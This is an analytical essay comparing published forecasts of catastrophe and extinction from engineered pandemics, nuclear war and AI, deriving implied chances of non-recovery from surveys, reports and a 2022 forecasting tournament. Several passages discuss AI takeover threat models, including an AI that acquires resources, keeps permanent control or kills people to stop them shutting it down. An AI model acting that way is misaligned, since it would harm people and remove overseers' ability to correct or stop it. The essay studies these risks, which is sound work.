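James Fodor's 2020 critique of Ord's book reached a much lower figure. Aird lists it as a 0.0002 percent chance of extinction from engineered pandemics over the coming hundred years. Fodor multiplied five probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| A disease capable of causing human extinction is possible | 1% |
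| Making it becomes feasible within a century | 10% |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% |
| Public policy fails to contain it in every major country | 10% |
| Medicine fails to produce an answer in time | 10% |

The product is 1 in 500,000, so Ord's estimate is about 17,000 times higher. Fodor counts only extinction, while Ord also includes unrecoverable collapse, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

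If the threshold is the release of a disease capable of causing extinction, the first three steps give a p of 1 in 5,000 and the last two give a q of 1 in 100. Fodor therefore expects humanity to survive 99 percent of such releases. He argues that a successful response in a single country would probably be enough to prevent extinction. He also expects treatments, tests and vaccines to develop faster than ways of causing disease, because far more research goes into preventing disease.

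The main weakness of this q is that policy and medicine could easily fail together. A disease that overwhelmed governments everywhere would also disrupt laboratories and factories. If medicine failed in half of the cases where policy had failed, instead of a tenth, q would be 5 percent and the total would be five times as high.

Will Bradshaw, who has a background in biosecurity, responded mainly to the earlier steps. Bradshaw thought it oddly strong to call such a disease very probably impossible, because the limits on what evolution produces are not physical limits. Most people Bradshaw had spoken to believed that causing extinction directly with a pandemic would be extremely hard at present, but Bradshaw expected the technology to improve drastically over a hundred years. Bradshaw objected most strongly to Fodor's doubt that anyone would want such an indiscriminate weapon, because the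 Soviet Union and other states had spent heavily on diseases meant to spread widely and kill civilians.

Bradshaw gave no alternative numbers, but we can see how far changes of this kind would move the result:

| Change to Fodor's figures | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 |
| Such a disease is 50% likely to be possible | 1 in 10,000 |
| Making it is also 50% likely to become feasible | 1 in 2,000 |
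| Its release is also 50% likely | 1 in 800 |
| All five steps are 51% likely | 1 in 30 |

Someone could accept all of Bradshaw's objections and still reach an estimate far below Ord's. If each of the first three steps has even odds, p is 12.5 percent, and q would have to be 27 percent, instead of Fodor's 1 percent, to reach 1 in 30. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether governments and medicine could stop the worst disease, a question Bradshaw's reply did not focus on.

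Fodor's estimate for AI, 0.05 percent, is useful because it includes a separate chance that the loss is permanent. He gave a 50 percent chance that people develop AI that can outperform humans at essentially everything, and then 10 percent each that it gains the power to take over, that it has a reason to, and that it either causes extinction or keeps permanent control. If the threshold is a takeover, p is 0.5 percent and q is 10 percent. Fodor's q is low because he expects an AI's goals to change over time, so people might not remain subservient.

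Rohin Shah replied that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate people was very unlikely to develop goals that led it to stop, and he put the probability of the last step, permanence, at 99 percent. His total for a takeover by many AI systems acting together was about 8 percent, 160 times Fodor's. Their disagreement about permanence accounts for a factor of 10, and their different estimates of how likely a takeover is account for the remaining factor of 16.

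Fodor thinks Ord exaggerates the risks from both AI and engineered pandemics. But Fodor's estimate for AI is 250 times his estimate for engineered pandemics, while Ord's estimate for AI is 3 times his estimate for engineered pandemics.

### Forecasts of AI-assisted pandemics

Recent forecasts concern much smaller events. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models. The median expert gave a 0.3 percent annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This estimate rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that the models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity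 risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by lone attackers might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI gave them the knowledge, laboratory skills and planning ability they now lack.

Forecasters have very little to check these numbers against. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says experts still disagree because no such attack has happened. A follow-up survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, also found that opinions varied widely about a human-caused outbreak in 2028. It counted outbreaks that caused either 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage, so its p covers more events and its figures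 aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

All of these are forecasts of p. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about 1 person in 80,000, and humanity would almost certainly recover from most epidemics above that threshold. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's q of 1 in 10,000, the experts' higher figure gives an r of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Over a century, that is about 1 in 6,700, more than 200 times lower than Ord's estimate.

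A fivefold rise in p makes r five times higher only if q stays the same, and AI could move q in either direction. Suppose that without AI the annual p is 0.3 percent and q is 1 in 1,000, and that AI adds another 1.2 percentage points to p:

| What AI adds | q for the added epidemics | Average q | Rise in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable attackers, who cause milder epidemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 1.4 times |
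| More attackers like the existing ones | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 times |
| Attackers who can cause far worse epidemics | 1 in 100 | 1 in 120 | 41 times |

The first row fits the lone attackers in the Centre for the Governance of AI's report, if AI mainly helps them do what experts can already do. The last row is closer to Ord's worry about groups that want to kill everyone. AI could also help researchers detect outbreaks and develop vaccines faster, which would lower q for every kind of attack and might prevent some small outbreaks from becoming epidemics.

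Ord's 1 in 30 already allows for a century of progress in biotechnology and for many more people being able to use it, so these forecasts don't justify multiplying it by five. AI would raise his figure only to the extent that it made attacks more likely or more deadly than he expected.

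## Two early rankings with a figure for each level of harm

Ord published no event probability for engineered pandemics, so q can't be calculated from his 1 in 30 estimate. Two earlier rankings gave separate chances for different levels of harm, using the same approach for AI, nuclear war and pandemics. For each hazard, dividing the chance of the more severe harm by the chance of the less severe harm gives an implied q.

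### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford answered an informal survey about disasters before 2100. For each hazard, they gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, and everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). The respondents were mainly academics who studied such risks, and they may not have been typical of experts. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a dot but did not state how many people took part.

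| Hazard | At least 1 million die | At least 1 billion die | Extinction | Chance of a billion deaths, given a million (implied) | q, given a billion deaths (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 20% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 33% | 10% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 8% | 1% |

A billion people were about 15 percent of humanity in 2008, so the threshold in the last column is close to the 10 percent threshold that many later forecasts use. These values of q cover only extinction and would be higher if they included unrecoverable collapse. They are also only a rough guide to what respondents believed, because the ratio of two medians may differ from a typical respondent's own ratio.

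By the median estimates, a billion deaths are twice as likely from nuclear war as from an AI disaster, but extinction is five times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. The order reverses because the implied q for AI is ten times that for nuclear war. Engineered pandemics also rank above AI for a billion deaths and below it for extinction, because their implied q is also lower than AI's.

The difference in extinction risk between engineered and natural pandemics also comes mostly from q. An engineered pandemic that kills a billion people is only twice as likely as a natural one that does, but extinction from an engineered pandemic is 40 times as likely as extinction from a natural one, so q is 20 times as high for engineered pandemics. This fits Ord's view that the main danger is a person who wants a disease to kill everyone.

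The figures for AI are unusual in implying that half of the AI disasters that kill a million people go on to kill a billion, and that all of those go on to kill everybody. That would make sense if respondents pictured a superintelligent AI as an opponent that humanity either stops early or can't stop at all. It could also be an effect of rounding, since someone who put the chance of a billion deaths at 5 percent and the chance of extinction at 4 percent might well have written 5 for both.

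The question's wording also raises q. It covered only deaths caused by superintelligent AI, not disasters caused by less capable systems. Some of those disasters might kill a billion people but would be unlikely to kill everyone, so including them would raise p by more than r.

### Reasons to doubt the survey's values of q

The implied q of 10 percent for nuclear war is very high compared with the estimates in Rodriguez's later study. It equals the top of her range for a catastrophe that kills 90 percent of people, so wars that killed at least a billion would have to be about that bad on average.

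Some respondents probably had wars like that in mind. When Sandberg and Bostrom asked for advice to policymakers, several people recommended nuclear disarmament, or at least cutting the number of weapons below the threshold for existential catastrophe. That advice makes sense only if they thought the arsenals of 2008 might exceed that threshold. Ord later drew the opposite conclusion about extinction from the research on nuclear winter.

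Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, which could also have raised q. They acknowledged that some people might have left a question blank to mean zero. This would matter most for extinction, which many people might consider impossible. Suppose seven people put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, and four others left the question blank because they thought it was zero. The median is 1 percent if the blanks are left out and 0.1 percent if they are counted as zeros. If the median for a billion deaths stayed at 10 percent, counting the blanks as zeros would lower q from 10 percent to 1 percent.

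The medians are also not entirely consistent. The survey's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom, but 4 percent for all wars combined. People could use such weapons outside a war, but that seems unlikely to be the main danger. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution and mentioned the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind.

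Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, add that people who answer a survey at a conference may influence each other. If so, a large number of answers would be weaker evidence than it seems. Remote, anonymous surveys might help, but Beard and colleagues doubt these would fully solve the problem in such a close-knit field.

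If Covid-19 had a natural origin, it was one of the predicted events. The median estimate of the chance of a natural pandemic killing at least a million people was 60 percent, and Covid-19 killed far more than that. We can learn very little about q from this, because Covid-19 never came close to killing a billion people.

### The infinite threshold and infinite impact

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, gave two probabilities for most of the hazards they covered. Dennis Pamlin worked for the Global Challenges Foundation, which published the report, and Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They defined the two levels of harm as follows:

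- An **infinite impact** is either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilization into a state of great suffering from which it never recovers.
- The **infinite threshold** is a level of harm that could set off a chain of events leading to a collapse of civilization and later to an infinite impact.

They define a collapse as a drastic and lasting worldwide fall in population and in political, economic and social complexity. They chose the word "infinite", which they did not mean mathematically, because ordinary cost-benefit methods stop working when there would be no future generations to compensate.

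An infinite impact is close to Ord's existential catastrophe, though it leaves out a permanent failure of civilization that involves neither extinction nor collapse. The chance of crossing the infinite threshold therefore serves as p, the chance of an infinite impact serves as r, and dividing them gives q:

| Hazard | Infinite threshold (p) | Infinite impact (r) | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% | Possibly 1 |
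| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 50 |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1 in 67 |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1000 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |

The figures cover the next 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200. "Unknown consequences" covers dangers that nobody has identified yet. For ecological catastrophe, Pamlin and Armstrong gave a threshold probability of 0.5 percent but no figure for infinite impact. They gave no figures for a collapse of the global economic and political system or for bad global governance.

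At the infinite threshold, the figures for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are all 5 percent, which is also the midpoint of the range for AI. At infinite impact, that midpoint is 1,000 times the figure for nuclear war and 50,000 times the figure for pandemics. As in the 2008 survey, AI ranks far above these hazards only because of q.

The infinite threshold is not very precise. When deciding which hazards to include, Pamlin and Armstrong asked whether an event could negatively affect two billion people, but when discussing pandemics, they wrote of a disease that could kill two billion. Many more wars would affect two billion people than would kill that many, so q could differ greatly between the two readings. If the estimates in the table are based on different readings for different hazards, their values of q aren't strictly comparable.

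### Nuclear war, pandemics and synthetic biology

Pamlin and Armstrong explained why their two figures for a pandemic are so far apart. A disease would not directly damage infrastructure or the rest of the ecosystem, as a nuclear war or extreme climate change would, so people would find it easier to cope after crossing the threshold. This is a good reason for a lower q, and Rodriguez later made a similar distinction. But the reason does not explain why q should be 50 times lower than for nuclear war, rather than 5 or 500 times lower.

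Pamlin and Armstrong also described a disease that would be much harder to survive. In nature, Ebola is essentially incurable, rabies is nearly always fatal, the common cold spreads extremely easily, and HIV spreads for a long time before it causes illness. A disease that combined these features would have an extreme death toll. If even 1 in 1000 threshold pandemics were like this, and 1 in 20 of those led to permanent ruin, they alone would give a q of 1 in 20,000, more than twice the implied figure. Pamlin and Armstrong must have thought such combinations were exceptionally rare or survivable.

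For nuclear war, they thought q depended mainly on whether a nuclear winter followed and how severe it was, which would depend partly on the season and the weather. They therefore thought the chance of an infinite impact could be estimated only once a war had started, although they still published a figure. Their claim about timing seems too strong, because anyone can average over seasons and weather before a war.

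Their sources for nuclear war included the interview with Luke Oman about nuclear winter. Their implied q of 1 in 1000 is 10 to 100 times higher than Oman's estimate. It could be higher because it also covers unrecoverable collapse, while Oman considered only extinction, but they did not show how they derived the figure from their sources.

The implied q for super-volcanoes is 15 times that for nuclear war, although Pamlin and Armstrong compared the effects of the two. The eruption would be more violent but less likely to start firestorms. Perhaps they had in mind eruptions much larger than the wars. Otherwise, it is hard to see why survivors would have so much more trouble recovering from an eruption.

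For synthetic biology, which includes engineered diseases, the 2015 report gives 1 percent for the infinite threshold and 0.01 percent for infinite impact. Aird's database lists the second figure as 0.0001 percent, which is a hundred times too low. The row above, for a global pandemic, correctly lists 0.0001 percent, so somebody probably copied that figure into the wrong row. Aird marked the 2015 report as not properly read and relied on a literature review by Beard and colleagues, so the mistake may have begun in that review.

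The error would lower the implied q for synthetic biology from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Non-recovery would then seem ten times less likely after a synthetic biology catastrophe than after nuclear war, when the correct figure makes it ten times more likely.

The correct figure also shows that damage to infrastructure can't be the main influence on q. Neither an engineered disease nor a natural one would damage infrastructure directly, but the implied q is 500 times higher for synthetic biology than for natural pandemics. Pamlin and Armstrong probably thought the worst cases were more likely with synthetic biology because, as they described it, it adds human intention to the usual risks of a pandemic.

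### Placeholder figures

Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers placeholder estimates and said some might change by orders of magnitude. Their sources range from detailed calculations for asteroids to guesses by interested experts for AI. Pamlin and Armstrong published the numbers partly because they thought a lack of figures might be one reason so few people were interested in these risks.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish between using a probability to predict an event, to set priorities, and to help different groups work together. A placeholder can be good enough for cooperation even if it is a poor prediction. Dividing one placeholder by another requires more accuracy than cooperation does, because errors in either one affect q. If p and r could each be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction,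 q could be wrong by a factor of 100.

Beard and colleagues criticise the 2015 report for lacking a transparent method of setting its probabilities. Pamlin and Armstrong reviewed the literature and held two workshops, but readers cannot tell how they turned this evidence into a particular number. Beard and colleagues suggest that an update could use the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and revise their estimates.

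### Why AI has the same figure at both levels

In the executive summary of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong call extremely intelligent AI a unique risk because "extinction is more likely than lesser impacts". They argue that nobody could easily control such a system. Whatever its original goals, it would probably try to become more intelligent and acquire as many resources as possible. If its goals did not include humanity's survival, it would have reason to build a world without humans.

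The chapter on probabilities describes the risk from AI as almost all or nothing. It reports that most experts assume an AI powerful enough to cross the infinite threshold could probably also cause an infinite impact. On this view, if people succeeded in building such an AI, it would very rapidly move beyond their control.

The argument is a good reason to expect a higher q for this kind of AI than for nuclear war, because a system that needed the resources people live on, and could stop them from taking back control, would leave them few chances to recover. But it does not show that q is 1. If extinction is "more likely than lesser impacts", q only has to be above one half. An AI that could cause an infinite impact also might not do so. If 80 percent of the systems that crossed the threshold could cause an infinite impact, and 60 percent of those did, q would be 48 percent.

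Losing control of an AI would not necessarily lead to extinction either. The 2015 argument does not consider that the AI might need very few resources to keep people alive, which is the possibility behind Redwood Research's later estimate of 25 percent. If the survivors of a takeover lived comfortably, their situation would not fit the definition of an infinite impact, even if Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe.

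The summary mentions AI disasters that could fall short of infinite impact, including AI-enabled warfare and the risks of other technologies that AI would make possible. A war fought with AI weapons could cross the infinite threshold and still leave survivors who could rebuild. If such disasters had even a 1 percent chance of happening, the figure for the threshold should be about a percentage point higher than the figure for infinite impact.

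Speed is another weak point. If AI became dangerous gradually, there could be disasters of intermediate size.

The published ranges alone don't determine q. A threshold probability of 10 percent and an infinite impact probability of 1 percent both fall within "0–10%" and would give a q of 0.1. The implied q of 1 depends entirely on Pamlin and Armstrong's statement that, for AI, there is no difference between the two levels. They made this confident claim about the hazard they said was the least understood of the twelve. They also warned that the only available estimates came from a small group, many of whom had a passion for AI.

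The chapter's notes cite only two sources for these estimates, the 2008 survey and a 2013 blog post with its readers' comments. The survey's medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5 percent, so the equal figures for AI may come partly from the survey.

### Comparison with Ord's figures

The two rankings put the hazards in the same order of q but disagree about nearly all the values:

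| Hazard | q from the 2008 survey | q from the 2015 report | Survey is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100% | Possibly 100% | 1 |
| Engineered pandemic or synthetic biology | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Natural or global pandemic | 1% | 0.002% | 500 |

Ord's q of 2 percent for nuclear war is a fifth of the survey's figure and 20 times the 2015 report's. His p of 5 percent for a full-scale war is the same as Pamlin and Armstrong's for crossing the infinite threshold. If the two events are about equally severe, the 20-fold gap between Ord's existential probability of 1 in 1000 and Pamlin and Armstrong's of 1 in 20,000 comes entirely from different views of how likely recovery is.

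The survey's r for nuclear war is 1 percent, 200 times the 0.005 percent in Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report. Different thresholds can't explain this gap, because the choice of threshold doesn't affect r. The real disagreement must be even larger, because the survey counted only extinction, while the 2015 report also counted permanent collapse.

The agreement about AI is weak evidence, because some of the same people contributed to more than one of these estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom ran the survey, and Bostrom's work on existential risk partly inspired the idea of an infinite impact. Pamlin and Armstrong thanked Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord for their help, and all three worked with Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute. Aird warns that many of the people who made such estimates had probably seen each other's figures and discussed them at length.

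For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI has a much higher q than nuclear war. An expert is three times as likely to support this claim if it is true as if it is false. If two experts support it independently, the person's confidence should rise to 90 percent. If the second expert is only repeating the first, their confidence should rise to just 75 percent.

Pamlin and Armstrong cited the survey for both AI and synthetic biology. Their range for AI is centred on the survey's 5 percent, but their 0.01 percent for synthetic biology is 200 times lower than the survey's 2 percent for engineered pandemics. In the survey, extinction from AI is 2.5 times as likely as extinction from an engineered pandemic, while in the 2015 report an infinite impact from AI is up to 1,000 times as likely as one from synthetic biology. Pamlin and Armstrong gave no reason for treating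 the survey's answers differently.

The range for AI, 0 to 10 percent, is also well below the 33 to 50 percent that Aird lists from Armstrong. That figure comes from an interview a year earlier and has no clear time limit. The 0 to 10 percent may not be Armstrong's own estimate, because Armstrong wrote the chapter describing the hazards, while Pamlin wrote most of the rest of the report, including the chapter on probabilities.

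## The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. As in the Oxford survey of 2008, participants estimated the chances of two levels of harm from each hazard, but they had four months to work on their answers instead of giving best guesses at a conference. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and existential risk in general.

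The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams, debated and revised their forecasts. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, each team also wrote up the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer and scored better the closer they came.

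A hazard counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the figures for AI and for natural hazards other than disease. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives those for nuclear weapons, and its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' totals.

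| Hazard | Group | Catastrophe (p) | Extinction (r) | Implied q, extinction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biosecurity experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
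| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Biosecurity experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Other natural hazards | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 8.6% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Any cause | All experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

### Nuclear war first for catastrophe, AI first for extinction

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. The order reverses because their implied q for AI is nearly ten times their implied q for nuclear weapons. The 2008 survey has the same reversal, but the tournament is better evidence of it because participants had months to notice inconsistent answers.

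The teams' written arguments about both hazards mentioned people in remote places. In a nuclear war between great powers, most of the targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere, and few people expected attacks on the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Some forecasters argued that an AI would also have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in such places. Others replied that an AI might want to stop people from shutting it down, or might use up resources they need to live. Neither reply applies to nuclear weapons, and the possibility of an active opponent probably explains much of the tenfold difference in q.

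Superforecasters' spending choices also depended on the question. They gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk. When the institute asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on avoiding catastrophes, they gave nuclear weapons the most and AI the second most. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as currently underfunded. The wording may also have contributed, since the first question mentioned existential risk and the second catastrophic risk.

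AI ranks above nuclear weapons for both catastrophe and extinction in the experts' figures, so they don't show this reversal. But AI experts judged AI and nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons, and people who choose to study a danger may rate it higher than others do. The experts' figures do show another reversal, with nuclear weapons ranking above engineered pathogens for catastrophe (8 versus 3 percent) but below them for extinction (0.55 versus 1 percent).

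Superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war were close to Ord's. Their p was 4 percent and their implied q was 1.9 percent, compared with his 5 and 2 percent. The agreement is partly coincidence, because Ord's q includes unrecoverable collapse and theirs doesn't. Someone who shares their view of extinction and also considers unrecoverable collapse a serious possibility should have a higher q than Ord.

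Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risk. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI is 5 times theirs for nuclear war. They differ even more about engineered diseases. Ord considers these 33 times as great a risk as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear weapons was 7 times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. Most of that sevenfold difference comes from p, since the superforecasters' values of q for the two hazards are similar. They evidently did not share Ord's expectation that someone would design a disease to kill everyone and come close to succeeding.

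### Why q rises with the date

Participants also gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, and the implied q depends heavily on the date:

| Hazard | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 2% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Other natural hazards | Superforecasters | 15% | 9% | 9% |

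The forecasts are cumulative, so the figures for 2100 include the risk before 2050. If we subtract that earlier risk, superforecasters' implied q is 25 percent for an AI catastrophe between 2050 and 2100, compared with 4 percent for one before 2050.

The rise in implied q makes sense for AI, because an early catastrophe would probably involve a person misusing AI or a weaker system that people could stop, while a later one could involve a system much more capable than humanity. For nuclear weapons, the rise fits Ord's worry about larger future arsenals. The last row, which covers asteroids and volcanoes, is a useful check because these hazards will be no more destructive in 2090 than in 2025, and their implied q does not rise.

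The reversal also depends on the date. Superforecasters rated nuclear weapons 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and 10 times as likely to cause extinction. They still rated nuclear weapons as more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2050, but rated AI as more likely to cause extinction by then.

### Where experts and superforecasters disagree

The experts gave higher chances of extinction for every hazard they judged. Part of each gap comes from p and part from q:

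| Hazard | Experts' r is higher by a factor of | Factor from p | Factor from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 7.4 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 100 | 3.8 | 27 |
| Natural pathogens | 5.6 | 0.85 | 6.5 |

The two groups disagree mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and nearly agree about how often one would end in extinction. For nuclear weapons and disease, their main disagreement is about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction.

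In the shorter-term nuclear forecasts, superforecasters and nuclear experts disagreed more about more severe outcomes. Superforecasters put the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 at 4 percent, and nuclear experts put it at 4.5 percent, although only four experts answered. The experts' figure was twice as high as the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 and 20 times as high for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict, which fits these figures. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one.

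For engineered diseases, the gap in q is very large, but only seven biosecurity experts answered the final survey. The institute kept these questions out of the main tournament because it worried that discussing them might give someone dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered them in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, so there is no record of why the experts' implied q was 33 percent.

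The main tournament did ask about pathogens that kill more than 1 percent of people, which gives a third level of harm:

| Pathogen and group | Over 1% die | Over 10% die | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 3.63% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered, biosecurity experts | 10.25% | 3% | 1% |
| Natural, biosecurity experts | 8.14% | 0.85% | 0.01% |

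Each group considered engineered and natural pathogens about equally likely to kill 1 percent of people. The experts' estimates diverge for higher death tolls, and they put extinction from an engineered pathogen at 100 times the probability of extinction from a natural one. Their figures also imply that an engineered pandemic that has killed 10 percent of humanity has a 33 percent chance of going on to cause extinction, while one that has killed 1 percent has a slightly lower chance, 29 percent, of reaching 10 percent. Yet going from 10 percent dead to extinction is a far larger step, since it reduces the population from about 7 billion to under 5,000. The figures make sense only if the experts believed that many of the worst diseases would come from deliberate attempts to kill everyone.

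Superforecasters moved in the opposite direction during the tournament. In the four months between the two surveys, their median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while their median for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. Their implied q must therefore have fallen considerably, although they had not formally debated the question. The experts' extinction figure rose slightly, but only seven of the 14 who answered the first survey answered the second, so the rise may reflect which experts remained.

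On most questions, few people changed their minds. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The experts were an unusual group. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement. Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out.

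Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers had a much lower implied q for AI. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median was 1.82 percent for an AI catastrophe and 0.088 percent for extinction, which gives a q of 4.8 percent, compared with 18 percent for superforecasters overall. They gave nearly the same chance of a catastrophe as other superforecasters but a much lower chance that it would lead to extinction. For the top fifth of AI experts, the implied q was 8 percent, compared with 25 percent for AI experts overall.

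It is hard to know how much this should count, partly because these groups had only 16 and 5 members. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other at length, so a high score may partly reflect knowing one's colleagues.

### Problems with dividing medians

Like the values of q from the 2008 survey, all of these come from dividing one median by another. Three invented forecasters show how misleading the result can be:

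| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |

Dividing the medians gives 5 percent, which is five times the median of the three individual ratios and matches nobody's view. The error is smaller when people who give high answers to one question also give high answers to the other. The institute found that answers were strongly correlated between hazards, so they are probably strongly correlated between the two levels of harm as well. This makes the ratios of medians more trustworthy, though they are still inexact.

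The Forecasting Research Institute has published the participants' anonymised forecasts, so anyone can calculate each person's ratio and take the median. That median would be a better measure of q than any figure in the tables above.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) used the individual answers to study how widely the extinction forecasts varied. Ten of 161 participants put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at exactly zero, and 7 of 163 did so for AI. Most of them were superforecasters. Grilo assumes they meant that the chance was astronomically low. A zero for extinction makes a person's q zero, or undefined if they also answered zero for catastrophe. These answers hardly affect the medians, because leaving out the lowest 4 to 6 percent of answers moves the median by only two or three percentile points. Blank answers could have had a much larger effect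 in the 2008 survey.

The spread among the other answers is a bigger problem. Grilo converted the forecasts to annual risks and left out the zeros. For AI, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th, and for nuclear weapons the ratio was about 5,800. Because the forecasts differ so much, the choice of average matters a great deal. For each hazard, the highest of the usual averages was about 22 times the lowest.

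The comparison between hazards is more robust than the individual figures. Extinction from AI is about ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons according to the median forecasts, and about six times as likely according to either kind of mean. But the order reverses among the most optimistic answers, where the nuclear figure at the 5th percentile is about seven times the AI figure.

The format of the question may also distort q. The institute ran a parallel survey of college graduates and found that asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages lowered their estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. People answering in percentages may not think to write 0.00001. This would inflate the chance of extinction more than the chance of catastrophe, and so raise q. The public's answers for nuclear weapons, 10 percent for catastrophe and 2 percent for extinction,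 imply a q of 20 percent, more than ten times the superforecasters' figure. An institute staff member thought the format had less effect on tournament participants, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

### Collapse, disempowerment and the follow-up study

A nuclear war that left ten million people who never rebuilt civilization would count as a catastrophe but not an extinction under the tournament's definitions. An AI takeover that killed nobody would count as neither, so the tournament has no p or q for that outcome. Extinction also had to happen by 2100, which excludes a slow decline that began with a war in the 2080s.

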